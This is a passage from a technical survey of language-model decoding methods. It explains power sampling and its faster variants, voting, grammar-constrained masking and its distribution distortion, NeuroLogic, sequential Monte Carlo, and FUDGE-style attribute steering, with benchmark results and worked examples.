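For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500, whose problems are like those used in the GRPO training. On programming, which the training had not covered, power sampling beat GRPO by 3.6 and 6.1 points. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it led GRPO by 59.8 points on HumanEval, both because power sampling worked well and because GRPO had made the model worse at coding than it was before training. That model had also been fine-tuned before the experiment, so its results are poor evidence about base models.

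Low temperature explains much of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. Power sampling still beat low temperature in all nine rows, by 1.5 to 14.7 points and by 6.6 on average.

Power sampling also kept more variety than training did. When Karan and Du drew several answers per MATH500 problem, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above one and matched the base model for large k. These benchmarks are not hard by current standards, and power sampling has failed to recover the gains from reinforcement learning on AIME, a tougher mathematics competition.

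### Faster versions

Several groups have since tried to make power sampling cheaper. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, did away with the repeated rewriting. They prove that the power distribution can be sampled one token at a time if the program weights each candidate token t by

p(t)^α × ζ(t)

where ζ(t) is the sum, over all possible continuations of t, of the continuation's probability raised to α. In the toy model with α = 2, "a" has a single certain continuation, so ζ is 1 and the weight is 0.16. "b" has three continuations at 1/3 each, so ζ is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 and the weight is 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12. These are the weights from before. Low temperature uses the first factor and leaves out ζ.

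The program can't add up all continuations either, so it estimates ζ from a sample of them. Ji and colleagues consider eight candidates at a time and sample eight continuations of each. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for the original method, and was slightly more accurate, at 75.8%.

They also tested majority voting, which the original paper did not. With 16 samples, it scored 78.9% on the same problems, above both versions of power sampling and slightly above GRPO. Like power sampling, voting relies only on the model's own probabilities, because it picks the answer the model reaches most often. But with Qwen2.5-7B it scored 67.0% on MATH500, where the fast version of power sampling scored 70.8%, and it was also behind on GPQA with all three base models. A much simpler procedure can therefore achieve some of what power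 sampling does, at least on problems with a short final answer.

In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept Metropolis-Hastings but changed where it restarts. The original algorithm restarts from a random position, although most tokens in a solution are nearly certain and come out the same when regenerated. Their version skips blocks that contain no token with much uncertainty, which made up 56.7% of blocks on HumanEval. In the other blocks, it restarts just before an uncertain token and tries five alternatives at once. The fastest setting ran 12.6 times as fast as their own implementation of the original.

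The speedup they report is better supported than the accuracy gains. Their best accuracies with Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA, but each comes from the best of four settings, chosen by score on the same benchmark. The GPQA figure also comes from a variant that ran at most 2.8 times as fast as the original. When they repeated the experiments with eight random seeds, the improvement on MATH500 was statistically significant, while HumanEval and GPQA showed no clear difference.

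A third approach, Power-SMC, generates a set of texts in parallel, which suits modern chips better than rewriting one text repeatedly. At intervals it drops the texts with low weights and copies those with high weights.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

The original Metropolis-Hastings sampler, the estimation of ζ from sampled continuations and Power-SMC would all sample exactly from the power distribution if they had unlimited computation. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, researchers at Lancaster University tested all three methods with a realistic amount of computation and found that none gets close to that distribution.

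These methods run into difficulty because the probabilities of long texts differ enormously. Two versions of a passage can easily differ by 10 in log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability), and raising their probabilities to the fourth power makes the ratio between them e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷. The Metropolis-Hastings program then accepts nearly every change that makes the text more probable and rejects nearly every other change, so it reaches a probable text and stays there. In the method of Ji and colleagues, the single most probable continuation dominates the estimate of ζ. In Power-SMC, a few texts soon carry nearly all the weight. The Lancaster group started one run with 64 texts, and 64 tokens later the effective number had fallen to about eight. By the end, the surviving texts came from six distinct openings.

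If the samplers are just searching for probable text, a simple search should work as well. The researchers tried best-of-N, sampling texts at temperature 0.25 and ranking them by the model's log-probability, either in total or averaged per token. They also tried a version that pauses every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable of 16 partial texts and replaces the other 12 with copies of those four. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

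| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned to match the power distribution | did not converge | 78.4% | 43.6% |

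Best-of-N with copying achieved between about 80% and all of Power-SMC's gain over low temperature, depending on the model. Plain best-of-N did worse on two of the three models. On GPQA, best-of-N with the average log-probability beat Power-SMC on all three models, by less than a point each time. The researchers did not measure accuracy for Karan and Du's original sampler, and their argument against it is based on how it accepts and rejects changes.

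The last row of the table comes from a more direct test. If the samplers miss the power distribution, one can ask whether hitting it would be better, and the Lancaster group answered this by fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal end point gives each text a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is β(α − 1) × log p(x), the exponential becomes p(x)^(α−1), and the product is p(x)^α, the power distribution. So a model can learn to produce it with no reward except its own original probabilities. The researchers trained a small add-on to the weights in stages, from α = 1.5 up to 4.

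On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method beat every other, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, where low temperature scored 35.1%. On Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it trailed Power-SMC on MATH500 and was slightly ahead on GPQA, with 29.2% against 28.0%. On the Qwen base model, training collapsed towards very short answers because the target itself favours them. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a text of 50 tokens is about 190 times as probable as one of 100 tokens, and with α = 4 the factor becomes 1.4 billion. Ordinary sampling still produces long texts because there are so many more of them, but raising probabilities to a power removes that advantage. Exact search in machine translation had the same problem and returned empty strings.

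For that base model, then, the practical samplers work partly because they don't sample accurately from their target distribution. The Lancaster results are consistent with the accuracy gains, but not with the explanation that the gains come from sampling a special distribution. Generating several texts and favouring the more probable ones gives most of the benefit.

### When a probable text is a correct one

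That conclusion seems to clash with an earlier result. Wang and Zhou also tried ranking their ten texts by log-probability, using PaLM-2 Large and the first 100 questions of GSM8K. Greedy decoding answered 44% correctly, compared with 37% when they chose the text with the highest total log-probability, 51% when they chose by the average per token, and 72% when they used their own score. Choosing by total log-probability therefore did worse than greedy decoding, even though preferring probable text helps in power sampling.

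Length probably accounts for most of the difference. The ten texts in that experiment ranged from a bare number to a full paragraph of working. Suppose a direct answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and a worked solution has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. The total log-probability is −2.4 for the direct answer and −5.1 for the worked solution, so the direct answer ranks higher even though each of its tokens is much less probable. The averages per token are −1.2 and −0.05, so the worked solution ranks higher by that measure. This fits the rise from 37% to 51%.

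Power sampling mostly avoids that contest. In Karan and Du's experiments, the models wrote out solutions under ordinary sampling too, averaging 600 tokens, so the choice was between worked solutions. Their algorithm also regenerates up to the end of the current block, so the old and new versions have the same number of tokens unless one finishes early. The Lancaster results show the same pattern. On the Qwen base model, best-of-N by total log-probability did slightly worse than a single low-temperature sample, while best-of-N by average log-probability did four points better. This explanation fits all three sets of numbers, but it is an inference, because nobody has run both experiments on one model with length held constant.

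Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, state the general condition exactly. Let P be the chance that a text from the power distribution is correct. As α increases, P changes at the rate

dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ

where δ is the average log-probability of correct texts minus that of wrong ones, with both averages taken under the current power distribution. More sharpening helps a question when correct texts are the more probable ones and hurts it when wrong texts are. The factor P(1 − P) means that it matters most when the model is right about half the time.

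In the toy model, if the "a" text is correct, δ is log 0.40 − log 0.20, or about 0.69, and sharpening helps. If the "b" texts are correct, δ is about −0.69 and sharpening does equal harm. Wang and Zhou's base model tended to answer directly, and wrong texts were often short and therefore probable, so δ would often have been negative.

The sign of δ differs from question to question, and it can change as α grows. Xiao and colleagues ran 20 MATH500 problems at five values of α. One problem had its best score at α = 16, another already had a perfect score at α = 2, and others peaked in between. The usual choice of α = 4 scored, on average, 17 percentage points lower than the best α for each problem.

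Computing δ requires knowing which answers are correct, so their method uses agreement among sampled answers as a stand-in. It checks whether the answers that agree with each other also have higher log-probabilities, then raises α for that question if they do and lowers it if they don't. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method reached 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 78.5% for GRPO. Xiao and colleagues list the 81.4% as single-answer accuracy, but the algorithm returns the winner of a majority vote over its samples. Ordinary majority voting is therefore a fairer comparison. It scored 78.9% in Ji and colleagues' test, so the adaptive part adds perhaps two or three points.

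### Sharpening before a vote

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that combining power sampling with voting often makes answers worse, even if each method helps on its own. They drew eight ordinary samples per question from three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, on one benchmark each for code, competition mathematics and physics. They then compared a plain vote with one that weighted each sample according to the power distribution for α = 4.

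Weighting lowered scores in seven of the nine settings, including all six in mathematics and physics. The largest drop was with Nvidia's Nemotron-4B on the mathematics benchmark, from 34.1% to 15.7%. In the three programming settings, Yang and colleagues picked the program most similar to the others instead of using majority voting, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. Weighting helped two models in those settings and hurt one.

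The toy model shows how this can happen. In the earlier case, the three "b" texts reach one number and the "a" text reaches another. The "b" number has 60% of the probability, so a plain vote picks it. At α = 2 its share falls to 43%, and the vote picks the "a" number instead. Power sampling favours individual texts with high probability, so it works against an answer whose probability is spread over many different derivations. This undermines voting, which is useful because it relies on agreement among different derivations. In one setting that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the typical share of probability on correct answers rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from leading the strongest wrong answer by 13.2 points to trailing it by 7.2.

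Their design makes the effect look stronger than it might be with a real power sampler. They reweighted eight existing samples instead of drawing new ones. An ordinary sample already turns up in proportion to p(x), so its extra weight is p(x)^(α−1), which here is p(x)³. A sample whose log-probability is 2 higher than another's therefore gets e⁶, or about 400, times the weight. One sample often outweighs the other seven combined, and the weighted vote then becomes best-of-eight by total log-probability, which favours short answers. Yang and colleagues found that weighted votes and repeated sampling gave the same answer on 99.55% of 1,118 questions, but they weighted texts that Power-SMC had already selected, not ordinary samples.

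Even so, the weighted vote beat a single ordinary sample in seven of the nine settings. The experiment therefore shows only that counting the answers usually works better with eight samples, not that probability is useless for choosing an answer.

Yang and colleagues also propose a milder weighting. It weights each of the eight samples by its log-probability rank instead of the raw value, and the weight stops increasing near the top of the ranking, so no sample can dominate through a huge lead. This weighting removed the large losses. Compared with a plain vote, it did better in five settings, tied in one and did worse in three, with changes from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 1.5.

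## Enforcing rules during generation

Power sampling and voting help only when the model's own probabilities favour the right answer. Developers can write some requirements as rules, which are a firmer guide than those probabilities. For example, software that reads JSON, a common format for structured data, needs every bracket and field name in place, and a translation may have to use a client's own term for a product. Constrained decoding applies such rules during generation without changing the model. Its strictest form, masking, removes every token that would break the rule.

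### Masking tokens

Developers usually describe a JSON format with a schema, which lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains masking with a schema that requires a single field, "value", containing a number. One valid output is `{"value": 5}`. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Before generation starts, the program converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text.
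2. At each step, the model computes its next-token probabilities as usual.
3. A parser compares the text so far with the grammar and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. At the start, an opening brace qualifies. After `{"val`, another opening brace does not, but `ue` does.
4. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
5. It draws a token from what remains, appends it and repeats. The end marker becomes available only once the text is complete.

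If Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, the probability of an allowed token t changes from p(t) to p(t)/Z. Suppose a model would start its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time, "Here" 10% of the time and an opening brace 30% of the time. If only the brace is allowed, Z is 0.3 and the brace's probability becomes 1.

OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which, unlike simpler pattern matchers, can describe brackets nested to any depth. The first request with a new schema usually takes up to ten seconds longer while the program prepares the grammar, but later requests have almost no added delay. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) likewise reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation.

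### Training and masking at OpenAI

OpenAI combined masking with fine-tuning. It trained a new version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas, and 93% of that model's outputs matched the schema on the company's own benchmark. Adding masking raised this to 100%. A GPT-4 model from June 2023 had scored below 40%, so training may account for most of the improvement, although the two models differ in other ways. The gain from masking still matters when a program makes many calls. At a 93% success rate, if failures are independent, ten outputs are all valid only 48% of the time.

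OpenAI lists several exceptions to the guarantee:

- The model may refuse an unsafe request, in which case the reply carries a refusal flag and does not follow the schema.
- Generation may hit a length limit or another stop condition before the JSON is complete.
- When the model calls several of the developer's functions in parallel, the calls may not match their schemas.
- The service supports only part of the JSON Schema standard.
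- The values inside a valid output can still be wrong.

Masking has since become common. When *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested commercial models, OpenAI's service could enforce grammars for JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, while Anthropic's and xAI's could enforce only JSON. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving open models, both include masking tools (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Parser Already Knows*).

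### Rules about words

Masking works well for rules about which token may come next. It is less useful for a rule that a word must appear somewhere in the text, because the word can still appear later after almost any next token. Lu and colleagues designed NeuroLogic for this second kind of rule. It is a form of beam search that tracks which parts of the rule each partial text has satisfied.

The user writes the rule as a list of clauses, and the text has to satisfy all of them. Each clause contains one or more alternatives, any of which is enough. For example, a rule might be

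(dog or dogs) and (throw or throws or threw) and (not cat)

At any point during generation, a clause is in one of four states:

| State | Example | Can it still change? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfied, reversible | "dog" has not appeared yet | Yes, if the word appears later |
| Unsatisfied, irreversible | "cat" has appeared | No |
| Satisfied, reversible | "cat" has not appeared so far | Yes, if the word appears later |
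| Satisfied, irreversible | "dog" has appeared | No |

At each step, the program extends every text in the beam by every possible token and then narrows down the results:

1. **Pruning.** It drops texts with an irreversibly unsatisfied clause. It also drops those that rank too low in probability or in the number of clauses satisfied.
2. **Grouping.** It groups the remaining texts by which clauses they have irreversibly satisfied. Without this step, texts that used the easy words early would fill the beam and then struggle to fit in the hard ones.
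3. **Selecting.** It ranks the texts within each group, then takes the best from each group in turn until the beam is full.

The ranking score is the log-probability of the text so far plus a bonus for a phrase in progress:

score = log p(text) + λ × (matched part of the phrase / whole phrase)

If the rule requires "apple tree" and the text reads "The boy climbs an apple", half of the phrase is present and the bonus is λ/2. At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring text among those that satisfy the most clauses. Because this is a search, it can leave some clauses unsatisfied.

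The bonus only rewards a phrase that the text has already begun. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A★esque Decoding*, added an estimate of what comes later, borrowing the idea from A-star, a classic search algorithm. For each candidate, the program generates a few more tokens and checks how probable the missing phrases become along the way. It adds

λ₂ × max log p(a missing phrase appears in the next ℓ tokens)

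to the score, where the maximum is over the missing phrases. In their example, "summer" is a likelier next word than "winter", but the sentence also has to include "snow". Looking ahead shows that "snow" is more probable after "winter", so the program prefers "winter". Looking five to seven tokens ahead worked best with the simplest version, and looking further made the results worse, probably because long guesses are less accurate.

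### Results on CommonGen

In the CommonGen benchmark, a model gets a few everyday concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and must write a sentence that uses all of them in some form. Lu and colleagues compared beam search with NeuroLogic on models from 2018 to 2020, so the results are mainly of historical interest. BLEU-4 measures how many four-word sequences a sentence shares with sentences written by people, and SPICE compares the objects and relationships described. Higher scores are better for both.

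| Model | Decoding | Required concepts used | BLEU-4 | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no task training | Beam search | 8.3% | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| | NeuroLogic | 96.0% | 23.5 | 31.4 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Beam search | 82.2% | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| | NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 26.7 | 30.3 |
| BART, fine-tuned | Beam search | 95.0% | 29.1 | 30.6 |
| | NeuroLogic | 98.7% | 30.6 | 31.0 |

Untuned GPT-2 with NeuroLogic used more of the concepts than fine-tuned GPT-2 with beam search, and scored higher on SPICE but slightly lower on BLEU-4. Earlier constrained methods had used about 97% of the concepts with the fine-tuned model, but scored only 16.8 to 18.6 on BLEU-4, compared with 24.7 for plain beam search. NeuroLogic enforced the rule without that loss of quality. The lookahead version raised BLEU-4 for untuned GPT-2 to 28.6, and human raters preferred its sentences to those from the fine-tuned versions.

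The rise from 8.3% to 96.0% overstates the ability that decoding elicited from the model. With beam search, the untuned GPT-2 ignored the list of concepts and wrote unrelated text. NeuroLogic supplied the required words, and the model wrote a plausible sentence around them.

A later test shows how much this depends on the model's starting probabilities. In *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, Mousavi and Termehchy (2023) ran NeuroLogic on Llama-2 7B without fine-tuning. With NeuroLogic but no prompt describing the task, the model used only 2.4% of the required concepts. It used 51.6% with the prompt alone and 95.9% with both. Mousavi and Termehchy suggest that a soft search like NeuroLogic works only when the model already gives suitable text a reasonable probability. This condition is also the first premise of the case for decoding.

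Their results also show that high average coverage can hide many incomplete sentences. The prompt and NeuroLogic together covered 95.9% of concepts, but only 83.4% of sentences contained all of the concepts they were supposed to. If a fine-tuned GPT-2 uses each of four concepts 82.2% of the time, independently, only about 46% of its sentences will contain all four.

### Whether fine-tuning learns the rule

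Lu and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned models' failures to underspecification, their term for the risk that training on examples teaches a model the style but not the rule. Several of their results fit this explanation. Ten times as much training data only modestly improved the fine-tuned GPT-2's use of the concepts. Even with all the training data, it used fewer of them than the untuned GPT-2 with NeuroLogic. On a recipe task, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on over a million recipes still left out 13.5% of the listed ingredients with beam search, and it added extra ingredients equal to 14.3% of the number listed. With NeuroLogic, these figures fell to 4.2% and 0.6%.

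Other results make the claim less convincing for fine-tuning in general. BART learned from the same CommonGen examples and reached 95.0% with beam search, within a point of untuned GPT-2 with NeuroLogic. So the examples were enough to teach most of the rule, but GPT-2 learned it less well. The comparison also favours the decoder, because NeuroLogic was given the exact rule and a list of acceptable word forms, while the fine-tuned models had to infer the rule from examples.

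Training data can also make a rule more explicit. Lu, Welleck and colleagues compared the lookahead version of NeuroLogic, their decoding method, with translation models trained on data altered to teach them to use required terms. The ordinary model used those terms 76.3% of the time, the best specially trained model 94.5%, and NeuroLogic 95.8%. Training on ordinary examples therefore leaves the rule underspecified, but better training data can fix much of this problem.

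### How masking changes the meaning

NeuroLogic searches for probable texts that satisfy a rule. Masking is simpler, but it can change the content of the output because at each step it checks only whether a token could lead to a valid text, not how likely the model is to finish that way.

Suppose a schema for loan decisions allows only "approve" and "reject". Given an application it would turn down, the model begins its answer with "approv" 90% of the time, nearly always to write "approval denied". In the table, "a" stands for "approv" and "b" for the opening of "reject".

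| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Share of all texts that start this way and are valid | Result with masking | Result with correct conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 1% | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| b | 0.1 | 90% | 9.0% | 10% | 91% |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid text, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged and picks "a" 90% of the time. It then blocks "approval denied", which leaves "approve" as the only ending. Correct conditioning keeps only the valid texts from the model's own distribution. These make up 9.9% of the total, and "approve" makes up 0.9%, so its probability should be 0.9/9.9, or about 9%. Masking instead approves the application 90% of the time, even though the original model nearly always rejects it.

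Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 or any five-digit string starting with 1, and only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the grammar then forced the remaining digits to be 0.

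To sample correctly, a program would have to choose each token t with probability proportional to

p(t) × c(t)

where c(t) is the chance that the model, writing freely after t, would produce a valid text. Masking replaces c(t) with 1 whenever it is above zero. Low temperature has a similar fault, and as with ζ in power sampling, the program can only estimate the missing factor.

The size of the distortion depends on the model and the prompt. If the model is already very likely to write valid text, c(t) is close to 1 for every likely token and masking changes little. Developers therefore have a reason to describe the format in the prompt, or to train the model on it as OpenAI did, even when a mask guarantees it. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) similarly attributes some empty outputs to grammars that are unnatural for a model without task training.

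### Repairing the distortion

The simplest fix is to generate texts without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This method, called rejection sampling, gives exactly the right distribution. It needs about ten attempts per valid text in the loan example, but may need millions when the grammar is strict and the text is long. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that are faster than rejection sampling and distort the distribution less than masking.

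Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding, with an algorithm called ASAp that learns from its earlier samples. ASAp starts out the same as masking, treating c(t) as 1 for every allowed token. After generating each text, it lowers its estimates to account for the probability the mask removed. In the loan example, one sample starting with "a" shows that 99% of what follows is invalid. The weights become 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "a" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "b", so the chance of "a" falls from 90% to about 8%. A sample starting with "b" then corrects the second weight to 0.09, and the chance of "a" settles at 9%. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the right values, but convergence can take a very long time because a real grammar has so many possible openings.

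Adaptive rejection sampling is as exact as ordinary rejection sampling, but it records dead ends to avoid repeating them. If everything invalid after "a" were a single dead end, removing it would raise the success rate from 9.9% to about 91% and keep the valid texts in their correct proportions. With many separate dead ends, the success rate would rise more slowly.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats masking and ASAp as versions of one algorithm that differ in how far they go back after an error. Masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the start. The paper's own method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent point where the model was uncertain. *AdapTrack* (2025) also backtracks, and aims to return one valid text twice as often as another if the model gives it twice the probability.

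Özgü and colleagues measured the overhead of these repairs. They also built their own, SHIM, which uses a small trained predictor to estimate c(t) from the parser's state. They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. They measured distance from the correct distribution using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Method | Average distance from the correct distribution | Seconds per text |
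|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, simpler version | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM was closer to the correct distribution than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars, while ASAp, with 100 samples, was further from it than masking on 11. More samples would probably have helped ASAp, but on a full grammar for SQL, the standard database query language, it needed about 84 minutes to produce a single text. In a smaller comparison of speed alone, adaptive rejection sampling rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts and took around four times as long as SHIM to return its first valid text. The experiment on the 14 grammars measured only how closely each method followed the model's probabilities, so it does not show whether the outputs were more often correct.

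### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, the technique behind Power-SMC, can also correct this distortion. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use it in this way:

1. The program starts a set of partial texts, called particles, and extends each one with masking.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by Z, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed. A particle that the mask has forced down an unlikely path therefore loses weight.
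3. If there are slower checks, such as running the code written so far, it multiplies the weight by their score as well.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it resamples, which copies heavy particles and drops light ones.
5. It repeats this until all the texts are complete.

With 100 particles in the loan example, about 90 start with "a" and ten with "b". The mask allows only 1% of the probability after "a" and 90% after "b", so the "a" particles have a total weight of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and the "b" particles have 10 × 0.9 = 9. The share of "a" is 0.9/9.9, or 9%, which is correct. With only five particles, all five would start with "a" in more than half of runs, and reweighting could not add any that start with "b".

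Loula and colleagues tested the method on data-science code, database queries, goal inference and molecule design. Small open models using it outperformed models more than eight times as large. It also needed between a fifth and a tenth as many particles as methods that apply the checks only at the end. Correcting the weights, adding the slower checks and resampling each contributed to the gains. The slower checks bring in outside information, for instance by running partial code on a test case, so the comparison with larger models is between a model with a checker and a model without one. But the methods that performed best also came closer to the correct distribution, which suggests that repairing the distortion helps too. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same technique with small models to control grammar in material for language learners.

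Guaranteeing that the output follows a rule can still make generation much slower and the text much worse. In Mousavi and Termehchy's CommonGen test, sequential Monte Carlo included every required concept in every sentence. With the same prompt, it took 25.3 seconds per sentence, compared with 5.3 for NeuroLogic, and its BLEU-4 score was 4.0, compared with 14.8. Part of the difference may come from how they set up the task, which had the program insert the concepts into gaps in a template.

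Another repair is to train the model with the mask on. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding complete texts that turn out well, so the model can learn which allowed tokens lead to good, valid endings. Because the training changes the weights, this method combines fine-tuning with decoding-time masking.

### Whether format rules harm reasoning

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models solve fewer problems when they must answer in a structured format. Many researchers blamed masking, and some of the fixes above aim partly to recover the lost accuracy. Others replied that the comparisons were unfair because the structured and free-form tests used different prompts.

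Lee and colleagues separated the two causes. They gave problems in mathematics, science and logic to six open models and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They always requested the format in the prompt, and sometimes also enforced it with a mask.

| Condition | Outputs in a valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
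| Format requested and enforced by masking | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Requesting the format in the prompt lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues conclude that the prompt causes most of the loss, which is true on average, but masking added more to the loss in some settings. When the six models answered MATH500 problems in JSON, they lost an average of 6.6 points without masking and 11.0 with it.

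Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that a suitable mask does no harm at all. Suppose the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, and the rule allows the correct answer. If that answer has probability p without a mask, masking raises it to

p / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No Z is greater than one, so the result is never less than p. In experiments with the same prompt and output format, the full set of constraints matched or beat unconstrained decoding.

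This proof is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found, because Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with no constraint, whereas Park and colleagues compare it with correct conditioning on the constraint. In the loan example, if "reject" is correct, ordinary sampling produces it 9% of the time and masking produces it 10% of the time, so masking helps slightly, as the proof requires. But masking also raises "approve" from 0.9% to 90%, and correct conditioning would have produced "reject" 91% of the time.

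The two groups also score answers differently, which may explain why one found a small loss and the other a gain. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the required format, while Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from malformed text. An unmasked output with the right number but a missing bracket therefore fails under the strict scoring and can pass under the lenient one. Strict scoring is more relevant to software that needs valid input, and lenient scoring to how the format affects reasoning.

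Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert their answers in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two, but used about twice as many tokens. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from prompted JSON and providers' own structured modes. The damage comes from making a model format its output before it has finished reasoning, and it is worst for models already near the limit of their ability.

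Nguyen and colleagues' results also support this. One of their tasks was to join the last letters of four names. Four of the six models scored 13 to 21 points lower when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer under constraints. The other two scored the same or higher. OpenAI recommends placing a JSON field for reasoning before the answer. Such a field helps some models, but it is not always an adequate substitute for free-form reasoning.

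Newer commercial models can avoid the loss. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when asked for a format than when answering freely. The first two also did well with JSON masking. But when a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 59 points. Lee and colleagues think its training for structured output focused on JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

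### Valid form and correct content

GPT-5.4 nano's failed outputs were valid XML, but they often had a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." where the answer should have been. The mask required an answer field containing some text, so it allowed these placeholders. Some of the older CommonGen methods had the same problem, producing sentences such as "Soap and water scrubbed dog with a towel," which contains all four required concepts but makes little sense.

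A rule can improve correctness only if it contains information about what is correct. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by dividing rules into three kinds. A format constraint fixes only the structure, such as the brackets and field names. A validity constraint uses facts about possible answers, such as the fact that joining the last letters of four names gives exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint fixes part of the working.

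Validity constraints improved results most consistently, by up to 17.4%. They can turn a wrong answer into a right one. For example, ruling out a five-letter string leaves more probability for the four-letter ones. Reasoning constraints were less dependable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6% on the AIME 2026 problems.

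The more wrong answers a validity constraint excludes, the more it can help. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a mask can guarantee that the model's answer is one of these. That still leaves 999 wrong answers to each problem, and the model has to do the mathematics to find the right one.

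## Steering by a score or reward

A mask can guarantee that an answer is a whole number, but nobody can write a grammar for "polite" or "a good summary". Developers can instead train a scorer on examples of such text. These scorers usually rate finished texts, but a decoder has to choose each token before the rest of the text exists. A program can either generate several finished answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N), or predict from a partial text how the finished text will score.

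### Forecasting the ending

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, derived such a forecast from Bayes' rule. Let a be the attribute the user wants, such as formality, and let t be a candidate for the next token. The rule gives

p(t | text so far, a) ∝ p(t | text so far) × P(a | text so far, t)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The language model supplies the first factor on the right. The second is the chance that the finished text will be formal if it continues with t, and a small classifier can learn to estimate it.

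Suppose the text so far is "Do you", and the model gives "want" a probability of 0.8 and "prefer" 0.2. If the classifier's estimated chance of a formal text is 10% after "want" and 80% after "prefer", multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.08 and 0.16. Rescaling these to sum to 1 raises the chance of "prefer" from 20% to 67%. The classifier's estimate is used in the same way as c(t), the chance of a valid ending, in the repairs to masking.

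To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text at every possible point and gave each opening the label of the whole text, so the classifier learns which openings tend to lead to which labels. In one of their tests, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables. The first line ended in "fear", and after seven syllables the model could have written "clear", which rhymes but comes too early. FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, so "clear" was the tenth syllable.

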